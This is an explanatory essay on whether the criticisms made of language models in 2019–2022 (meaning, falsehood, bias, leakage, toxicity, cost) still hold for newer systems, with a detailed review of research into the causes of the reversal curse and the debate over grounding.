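# Do the risks identified in large language models persist in multimodal, tool-using and fine-tuned systems?

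## What were language models criticised for before ChatGPT?

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Software can use it to write new text by repeatedly choosing a word from those probabilities. These models are now used in chatbots, search engines, translation services and programming assistants. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the chatbot that made them famous, appeared in November 2022.

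The main objections to language models predate ChatGPT. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers argued that the models have no grasp of meaning, state falsehoods, repeat social prejudice, leak private data, produce abuse and cost too much to build. Most of these critics were writing about models that were trained only on text and could only predict more of it. Today's systems also process images, search the web, run code and change files, and their developers train them further on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers. Whether an old objection still holds depends a good deal on what caused the flaw. A prejudice learned from web text could persist through any change to the software around the model, whereas connecting a search engine might fix a model's ignorance of recent news.

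### How a language model worked in 2020

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small separate program cuts "unbelievable" into, say, "un", "believ" and "able", and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on all those before it. In symbols, the probability of a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

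$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training needs little more than a large pile of text. At every position the model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the training software looks up which token really came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) so as to reduce the average penalty:

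$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the penalty at that position is about 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. This penalty is the training objective, which training minimises. It favours accurate predictions of what somebody wrote, regardless of whether the text is true or decent.

Google's BERT learned from a variant of the task. Its developers hid words in the middle of sentences and trained the model to fill them in using the words on either side. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I like ___ sprouts". Such a model is poorly suited to writing paragraphs but very good at sorting and labelling them.

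Nearly all these models use a transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 for machine translation. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A self-attention layer then compares the vector at each position with those at other positions, gives each comparison a weight, and mixes the vectors in proportion to the weights. This lets the vector for "it" in "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big" take up information from "trophy". A feedforward layer then transforms each vector separately. The network adds each layer's output to its input and passes the sum on. After dozens of these layer pairs, it converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

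Researchers call the long first stage of training pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since web pages also contain lists of questions. In 2020, developers usually made a base model useful by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on a few thousand labelled examples of a single task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, until it did that task well. A bank and a hospital might each fine-tune a copy of BERT for their own purposes. With GPT-3, users could instead describe the task in the prompt, perhaps with some examples, and the model would often do a passable job with no change to its parameters. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained it to do this or expected that it could.

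### What developers changed afterwards

Post-training is the developer's later training of the base model, and it usually combines several methods. In instruction tuning, people write good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, with the same penalty as before. Preference training changes the objective. People compare two answers, A and B, to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that

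$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The commentator Eryk Salvaggio (2026) describes it as part of an industry's effort to calibrate text to an imagined reader.

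For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the human judge with an automatic check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final number or runs the code against tests, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what earned reward as well as what a person would have written next.

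A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text, and its output is usually still text. For images, a common design cuts the picture into small squares, which a neural network called an encoder turns into vectors. Another small layer converts these to the format of the model's token vectors, and the transformer then processes picture and words as one sequence. The developer trains the combined model on pictures with captions, or with questions and answers about them. In many such models, the encoder was first trained to match images to captions, the method of OpenAI's CLIP (2021), so human descriptions have also influenced how the model processes images.

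Models use tools through text too. The developer describes the available tools in the model's instructions. When a search would help, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output such as the word "search" and a query in a fixed format. Software outside the model detects the call, runs the search and pastes the result into the model's text. The model then continues with another call or an answer. This loop can run twice or several hundred times, and the software may also execute code, send an email or change a database. Salvaggio gives the example of a chatbot that can use live data to tell whether a train has left the station, but receives that data as text, like everything else in the prompt.

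Users interact with a system that includes the model, its instructions, tools, filters and interface. Bommasani and colleagues made much the same distinction between model and system in 2021, when they wrote that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if developers took enough precautions downstream.

### Who the critics were and which models they knew

The most famous critique began in private messages on Twitter. According to KVIA's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, wrote to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, in September 2020 to ask for something to read on the ethics of large language models. The two of them and five co-authors, four of them at Google, had their own paper ready by a conference deadline on 7 October, as Bender recalled in *On the dangers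 of stochastic parrots* (2022), a talk about the paper's history. The paper surveyed existing work and argued a position, and it contained no new experiments.

In late November Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru's employment ended within days. She and Bender say Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had said she would resign unless the company met certain conditions. Dean also complained that the draft ignored recent work on energy efficiency and on reducing bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* the following March under four names, including the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

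The argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender and colleagues, dates from the autumn of 2020, when few people used language models to generate text. The paper lists large models ranging from BERT and its relatives, with up to a few hundred million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion. Google already used BERT in its search engine, as one signal among others and out of users' sight. But OpenAI gave only a limited pool of people access to GPT-3, which could write free-form text, and MIT Technology Review wrote of "a few high-profile cases" of machine text fooling readers, including a student's self-help blog that went viral. Much of what Bender and colleagues wrote about the harms of synthetic text was a forecast from laboratory demonstrations and a handful of incidents.

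"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al., 2021) defined a language model as any system trained to predict a string from its context. This covers BERT, GPT-3 and the word-counting models of the 1980s, because it specifies a training objective but no architecture. Present-day chatbots fit the definition less neatly because they are trained with reward as well as prediction. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, instead classifies systems by what they produce, and groups large language models with image and video generators as machines for making synthetic media.

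Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, a team led from the AI laboratory DeepMind, drew up a much longer list in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, the disclosure of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and effects on work, access and the environment. They labelled each risk as observed or anticipated. They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and took most of their examples from GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. They left out harms that arise during training, such as the working conditions of data labellers. They also left out models that combine language with vision or robotics, which they said need separate risk assessments, though they thought several of their points would apply to those models too.

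Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred people at Stanford University, looked beyond text. They coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and had in mind CLIP and the image generator DALL-E as well as BERT and GPT-3. They worried particularly that adapted models would inherit defects. By 2021 almost all leading language software descended from a few base models, so an improvement or a defect in one of these could spread everywhere at once. They went as far as to say that every adapted model blindly inherits any flaw in its base. This seems to conflict with their remark that downstream precautions can make a toxic model tolerable, unless a model can inherit a flaw without displaying it to users.

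### What they objected to

Bender and colleagues argued that language models lack meaning, first because of their training data. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, they wrote, but a text corpus contains only the forms. Bender and Alexander Koller had made this case in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable. The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues added that people speak with an intention, against a background they share with the listener, and with some idea of what the listener is thinking. They held that a model has none of this because its training never involved sharing thoughts with anyone. Readers find sense in the output, they argued, because they are used to there being somebody behind the words. They called the model a stochastic parrot because it produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of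 linguistic forms" according to probability. They anticipated the reply that developers can steer a model's style or topic from outside, and denied that steering amounts to intent. They suggested that one way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

Criticism of language models' reasoning focused mainly on the tests used to measure it. BERT had set records on benchmarks meant to measure language understanding and common sense, but Bender and colleagues attributed this success to spurious cues in the test data. For example, if the right answers contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well without following any argument. Researchers had exposed such shortcuts by editing the cues out. This is good evidence against those particular scores, but it does not establish Bender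 and colleagues' general claim that language models understand nothing, which has to rest on the argument about form and meaning.

Weidinger and colleagues give the fullest account of falsehood in language models. Later writers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. A model estimates how likely a sentence is, and many likely sentences are untrue. Web text contains errors and propaganda, as well as novels and jokes not meant as fact. Removing the false text would not be enough, because a model that has seen only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". Negated sentences also look very much like affirmative ones, and in one study models of BERT's generation did not reliably distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly". The truth of some sentences, such as "Obama is president", also depends on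 when they are said.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) concluded that larger models would not fully solve the problem of false output, because language models give some probability to false sentences. It added that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. The argument about larger models is incomplete, because a model can give a false sentence some probability without asserting it, and what a user reads also depends on how the developer selects and checks the output.

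Critics argued that language models pick up bias from their training text, and that filtering the text can make the bias worse. Bender and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a far larger crawl of the web with a classifier that favoured pages resembling GPT-2's. Another widely used dataset excluded any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and Bender and colleagues thought this must also have reduced the number of pages by and for LGBTQ people.

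Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3 completed analogies and matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. They suggest that such bias may come from how the software picks words, as well as from its training data. If it always picks the single most probable next word, the majority view crowds out the rest, even where the training text was mixed.

Both groups also blamed the training text for toxic output, such as slurs and threats. Bender and colleagues relied on work by Samuel Gehman's team, who had used harmless prompts to get abuse from such models and had found 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. Filtering has its own drawback, because automatic toxicity detectors wrongly flag African American English more often than other text, as Weidinger and colleagues noted.

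Language models were criticised for leaking data by reproducing their training text. Nicholas Carlini's team sampled text from GPT-2 and estimated that at least 0.1 per cent of the samples were word-for-word copies of training data, some containing personal details. Larger models were more vulnerable. The Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Weidinger and colleagues, who report both cases, distinguished leaks from correct guesses. A model might infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from the way they write, even with no record of that person in its training data, in which case deleting records would not protect them. They classed this second risk as anticipated rather than observed.

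The remaining criticisms were aimed more at the developers than at the models. Bender and colleagues objected to the energy and money used in training, to datasets too big to document, and to the diversion of research effort from other approaches. They traced these problems to institutions that seemed to be competing to produce the largest model.

| Criticism | What the critics objected to | Cause they named | Authors |
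|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fluent text with no understanding or intent behind it | Training data hold form without meaning; training never involves a listener | Bender and colleagues |
| Reasoning | High test scores that do not reflect understanding | Spurious cues in the tests; skill at manipulating form alone | Bender and colleagues |
| Falsehood | Untrue statements in fluent prose | The objective tracks likelihood, not truth; false and fictional training text; no link to time, place or speaker | Weidinger and colleagues |
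| Bias | Stereotypes, exclusion, weaker service for some groups and languages | Unrepresentative web data; filtering; always choosing the likeliest word | Bender and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues |
| Data leakage | Disclosure of personal details from the training text | Private data in the corpus; memorisation, which grows with model size | Bender and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues |
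| Toxic output | Abuse, even after harmless prompts | Abusive language in the training text | Bender and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues |
| Cost and conduct | Energy use, expense, undocumented data, neglected alternatives | Developers' pursuit of ever larger models and datasets | Bender and colleagues |

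## How can one tell what causes a flaw?

The critics of 2020 and 2021 mostly inferred causes from how developers built language models. If a model learns from web text, and web text contains prejudice, the text is an obvious possible cause. To test this kind of explanation, researchers change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the flaw goes away.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
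|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add, remove or rewrite training text | Network, objective, amount of training |
| Training objective | Have the model fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token | Network, text |
| Architecture | Replace one part of the network, such as the way it represents word order | Text, objective |
| Scale | Train smaller and larger versions | Text, objective, design |
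| Post-training | Test the base model beside the version the developer trained further | Base model |
| System | Switch search, code execution or filters on and off | Model |
| Conditions of use | Reword the question, put the relevant fact in the prompt, or let the model write out its reasoning first | Model and system |

A matched comparison tests the same model on the same task with only one thing changed, usually by comparing two training runs or two settings. In one variation, researchers have swapped fine-tuning datasets between models to see whether a bias comes from the dataset or the base model. Theorists have also tried to identify causes without experiments, for instance by deriving a minimum rate of hallucination from the training objective.

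### What a matched comparison cannot show

Comparisons between commercial models are rarely matched. Suppose GPT-4 avoids a mistake that GPT-3 made. Between the two, OpenAI changed the training text and the post-training, added image input, and did not publish GPT-4's size. The comparison shows that a language model can avoid the mistake, but not which change was responsible. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, had to study such models entirely through their answers, because outsiders have no access to the weights (parameters) or the training data. Outsiders can still change a setting that the developer provides, such as whether extended reasoning is on or off. That is a matched comparison, though it only tests the system and the conditions of use.

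Even with full access, some things are hard to change one at a time. A model that fills in blanks usually has to look at the words on both sides of the blank, so changing the training objective tends to change the attention pattern too. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model twice, so researchers fine-tune an existing model or train a tiny one, and then have to argue that the result carries over. A change that has no effect in one setup may also have one in another.

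### The reversal curse

All of these difficulties turn up in research on the reversal curse, a flaw whose cause many teams have tried to isolate. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described it ten months after ChatGPT appeared, so it was not among the original criticisms. A model that learns "A is B" from its training text often cannot say who or what B is. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

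For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues invented people, so that no model could have seen facts about them before. Thirty facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), thirty put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), and thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be reversed. The team wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, making 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these and asked it about the facts in new wordings.

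When the question followed the order of the training sentence, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description 50.0 per cent. Descriptions are longer, so an exact match is harder. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0 per cent for names and 0.1 per cent for descriptions.

The model might have learned the reversed fact slightly, without ever ranking the correct name first. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same dataset. They found no detectable difference in any of twelve training runs, on models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models did not help, nor did paraphrases, a dataset more than ten times larger or a different family of models. These models were fine-tuned, but Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same complete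 failure in models they had trained from scratch.

The evidence from real facts is weaker. In a test based on a list of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but the child of that parent only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions from this test tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often, or in which order, each fact appears in GPT-4's training text. Post-training could also have caused the gap, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. The team therefore tested base models from Meta's Llama-1 family, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

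### The left-to-right objective

The training objective is the most obvious possible cause. Training on "A is B" from left to right trains a model to predict B after A, but not A after B.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a language model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in missing text. They trained it on sentences about Berglund and colleagues' invented people, with the name first. With next-token prediction, GLM scored 0 per cent on reversed questions. With blank-filling, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 88 per cent and the 10-billion-parameter version scored 74 per cent.

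GLM's developers had pretrained it on blank-filling, which might have prepared it to benefit from blank-filling during fine-tuning. But Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama, which had only ever predicted next tokens, to fill in blanks, and its score on reversed questions rose by about 70 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the objective matters, although a change to the model's attention may also have contributed. Lv and colleagues call the objective one of many potential factors. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, which also learned by filling in hidden words, is immune to the reversal curse, but BERT differs from GPT-style models in so many ways that this adds little evidence about the objective.

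Diffusion language models use a related objective to write whole texts. In training, the model learns to restore hidden tokens in a passage from those still visible on either side. The share of hidden tokens is random and ranges from none to all. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. Two such models are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

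Masked diffusion models suffer much less from the reversal curse, and the usual explanation is that they learn to predict in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill in "[blank] is B". The reversed question has the form "B is [blank]", and it isn't obvious why learning the first form should help with the second.

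Their answer comes from a network with a single attention layer. In such a network, the score for answer A at blank position $i$ is

$$z_i(A)=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y_{A,x_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the token at position $k$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention that the blank pays to that position. $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A, wherever B stands. Training on "[blank] is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the question "B is [blank]" draws on the same number. A left-to-right network trained on "A is B" sees A and predicts B. That increases $Y_{B,A}$, a different number, and leaves $Y_{A,B}$ exactly where it was.

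Whether "wherever B stands" holds depends on how the architecture handles position. Many older transformers add a position signal to each token's vector, so B at the start of a sentence gives the model a different input from B at the end. Most newer designs use position only to compute the attention weights. Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only the position method in a one-layer diffusion model trained on ten-token sequences in one order. Accuracy on reversed questions was 11.5 per cent with the older method, 43.1 per cent with rotary encoding, which most current models use, and 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, a third method. All three versions scored above 98 per cent in the trained order. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0 per cent on the reversed questions. So the training objective made the improvement possible, but its size depended mostly on the architecture.

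The mathematical proof covers only the one-layer network. Large models show a similar pattern. After fine-tuning on parent-to-child facts, LLaDA answered 48.3 per cent of reversed questions and Dream 50.0 per cent, while three autoregressive models scored between 0.5 and 15.9 per cent. One of the three, Qwen-3.5, a recent model built for reasoning, scored 3.0 per cent. The large models also differ in pretraining, so this comparison isn't matched.

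### The training data

If the objective were the whole cause, changing the data would not help a left-to-right model. The most direct change is to add text in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Training on both versions takes more computation, so they also compared models trained with equal computation and found that the reverse-trained ones did far better on reversal tasks.

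In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added training sentences that carry no new information, such as "the name of Alice is Alice", and never showed the model the reversed fact. They proved that this is enough to break the reversal curse in a simplified one-layer transformer.

The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. Among all the weights that fit the training data, it favours those with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is low when its rows repeat one pattern. A two-by-two matrix gives the idea. Let the columns stand for the name in the question (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the name in the answer:

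$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 at the lower left represents the fact in the training data, which links Alice to her husband Bob. The other two 1s come from the added sentences, which link each name to itself. The reversed link, from Bob to Alice, is $x$, which no training sentence specifies. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if $x=0$ and exactly 2 if $x=1$, so the favoured solution includes the reversed link. Without the added sentences, the diagonal entries can also be zero, and the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm then contains only the forward fact. The full proof also assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

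The remedy works only partly in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50 per cent. The result depended on the phrasing. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did nothing for the reversed questions, and the model often learned to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. The version that worked was "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", with the forward fact repeated six times. This sentence arguably comes close to teaching the reversed fact, since it leaves out only the husband's name. Accuracy also depended on how many tokens a name takes up. It was nearly 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers such as "34", and about 10 per cent for three-token names such as "Catalina". Still, the improvement came from a change in the data, while the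 model's architecture and left-to-right objective stayed the same.

### Names and concepts

The effect of name length fits a third explanation, that the flaw comes from the way transformers represent things. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on artificial facts. The training data contained each fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for a second group, and the models were tested on the missing direction. When every entity had its own single vector, the models largely succeeded. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When the same entities instead had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent.

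So a left-to-right transformer can learn to reverse facts, given enough examples of other facts in both directions and a separate vector for each entity. Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why this fails when entities are identified by name instead. First, a transformer's lower layers form the representation of an entity in the input, its upper layers form the representation of an entity it is about to output, and nothing in its design ties the two together. Second, similar names activate overlapping sets of units, so a training step that changes what the network stores about one person also changes what it stores about people with similar names, in proportion to the overlap.

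They tested each idea by changing the design. First they made the network predict the vector of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, which gives an entity the same representation in both roles. This model could reverse many facts, though it did worse as the network got deeper or more entities shared a name. Then they replaced part of the network with a memory layer, which keeps the entries for different names apart, and accuracy rose much further. A widened version of the ordinary network, with almost the same number of parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million), improved only a little, so extra capacity did not explain the gain. The memory layer did not improve a standard transformer that still predicted names.

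The first of these changes also altered the objective, because the network no longer predicted tokens. The experiment therefore separates architecture from objective less clearly than the memory-layer comparison isolates the effect of overlapping names. Wang and Sun acknowledge that both designs rely heavily on human help, since the researchers had to know in advance where each entity was in the text and that every name belonged to exactly one entity.

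### Several remedies for one flaw

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the internals of models that no longer show the reversal curse. It covers BERT-style models, which fill in blanks, and left-to-right models trained on a sentence with words hidden, followed by the same sentence in full. The left-to-right models are still trained by next-token prediction, but to predict A in the full sentence, they have to work it out from the version that shows only B.

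When the researchers never hid A, both methods stopped working, and accuracy on reversed questions fell from as much as 100 per cent to 0 per cent on all three datasets where they ran this test. The models needed practice at producing A from B. The researchers then compared the network's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two differed about as much as the activity for different facts. They also trained a simple linear classifier to pick out the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right models, the classifier could not distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact. In the blank-filling models, it mostly confused that step with a step to another fact about the same entity.

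Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The classifier could only detect linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link between them. Some of their comparisons also set BERT against Google's much larger Gemma, so the models differed in more than their training objective. Still, the conclusion fits the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are separate numbers. A diffusion model learns both because training sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. On this account, the improved models have learned two associations where the ordinary model learned one, but they have not learned that the two sentences state the same fact.

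Researchers have reduced the reversal curse by changing the objective, the data, the position encoding or the representation of names. If any one of these were the sole cause, the other remedies should have failed. The curse probably needs several conditions at once: text that states a fact in one order, an objective that rewards only predicting what comes next, and a network that ties what it learns to that order. Changing any of them can help. A successful remedy therefore shows that what it changed matters in that setup, but not whether something else matters too. A failed remedy shows even less, because Berglund and colleagues tried several changes to the data without success, and a different change to the data later worked.

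The same caution applies to the older criticisms. If a developer filters a dataset and the model's output becomes less biased, the data contributed to the bias, but the method of choosing words may have contributed too.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights, not facts stated in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a prompt with three worked examples, the sentence "A is B" and then the reversed question, models of every size, down to 350 million parameters, got between 96.67 and 100 per cent right.

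Commercial models still show a mild form of the reversal curse when they answer from memory. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including several leading ones from 2025, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete when given the original Wikipedia passage, it correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions that followed the passage's order and 74 per cent of reversed ones. With extended reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Much of the improvement since 2023 may come from training text that states facts in both orders, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

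In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it, but this doesn't quite follow, because a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. A model that has only learned that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club can start from the option "Oasis" and recall the club. Extended reasoning may help in a similar way, if the model writes down candidates and checks each in the direction it knows.

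Search can avoid the problem by putting the fact in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its weights. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 20,000 artificial relations, nearly all of them in both directions, and tested the 200 reversals they had left out. The ordinary model scored close to zero. A second model, which received the relevant training document in its prompt along with some irrelevant ones, got most of the reversals right. Adding only irrelevant documents made little difference.

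The second model had two advantages that a real search system may lack. First, the researchers ensured that the prompt always contained at least one relevant document, whereas a search engine can miss it. Second, about an eighth of the model's training sequences contained a fact together with its reverse, so it had learned to use one part of a text to complete another. When Lampinen and colleagues removed those sequences, accuracy on the reversed questions fell to around 12 per cent, even with the right document in the prompt. Present-day chatbots get plenty of this kind of training from ordinary text, so finding the document is probably the harder part for them. Search also doesn't change the weights, so a chatbot with a search tool can still fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if it answers from memory or if the search returns no page that mentions them both.

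## Does training on images answer the objection that language models lack meaning?

The objection about meaning looks like the easiest of the early criticisms to answer by changing the training data. If the problem is that a model sees only text, its developer can add images, as the leading developers have done since GPT-4 in 2023. People still disagree about whether this helps, partly because the original argument was much narrower than the slogan based on it.

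### The argument of 2020

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from definitions. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as ink on paper, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking, and it concerns something outside language: a window that the speaker would like open, say, or a bank account, or an imaginary world. Meaning is a set of pairs,

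$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

in which each expression $e$ from the set $E$ goes with an intent $i$, from the set $I$, that people can use it to evoke. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$.

Conventional meaning lies between the two. It is the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses. A listener works it out first and then guesses the speaker's intent. One of the paper's examples, from the psychologist Herbert Clark, is a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener has to know about the hand tucked inside the coat and guess that the photographer wants that pose.

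Bender and Koller call a system a language model if it is trained only to predict strings. They argue that such a system cannot learn which expressions ($E$) go with which communicative intents ($I$), because its data contain only expressions, however large the corpus.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and in time learns to predict B's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk, which only needs to be coherent. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar-looking messages that way. But when a bear attacks and A begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus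 can't help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea about the bear, one of its answers was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store.

The octopus story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus does not know what the messages mean, which follows from the definitions however well it performs. The second is a prediction that its lack of understanding will show. A system trained only on form, they wrote, "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

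Bender and Koller's forecast about pure language models was too pessimistic. In an appendix, they had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" several times. It never gave the right answer, and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI also trained purely on next-token prediction, could do sums of that size the same year. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that current models also often give plausible answers about coconut catapults, another of Bender and Koller's examples. However, most of those models have had post-training and many have been trained on images, so they are not the pure language models that the forecast was about. Gyges gives a cleaner example in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, an essay against the "stochastic parrot" slogan. An early version of GPT-4 worked out how to stack a book, nine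 eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, starting with the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and the laptop on top of them. That version was reportedly trained on text alone, but only OpenAI knows exactly what went into it.

### What the paper conceded

A second thought experiment in the 2020 paper comes much closer to present-day models. A system is trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing connecting any photograph to any sentence. It is then shown a picture and asked, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller admit that the test is ridiculous, but they use it to show that the training data lacks the link between sentence and picture.

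A captioned photograph supplies that link. They accepted that a model given added grounding data, which connects words to something other than words, might learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". They cited existing work that trained models on text together with photographs, and called it an exciting avenue.

Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub would not know how to run a program, because the code alone does not show what it does. Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, short pieces of code that state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller also conceded this point in part, agreeing that a learner could get "partial grounding" from the tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Reinforcement learning on code provides more grounding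 than this, because it rewards the model for passing tests. By the standard Bender and Koller set in 2020, a model trained this way has some claim to the meaning of Java even if it has never processed an image.

It is harder to say how much captions teach a model about meaning. In the same paper, Bender and Koller deny that children learn language from exposure alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Television, like a captioned image, pairs words with pictures. If the comparison carries over to machines, captioned images are poor evidence about meaning, because a caption shows what a word refers to but seldom what someone wanted a listener to do. It may not carry over, because language models learn plenty from passive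 exposure that children apparently don't.

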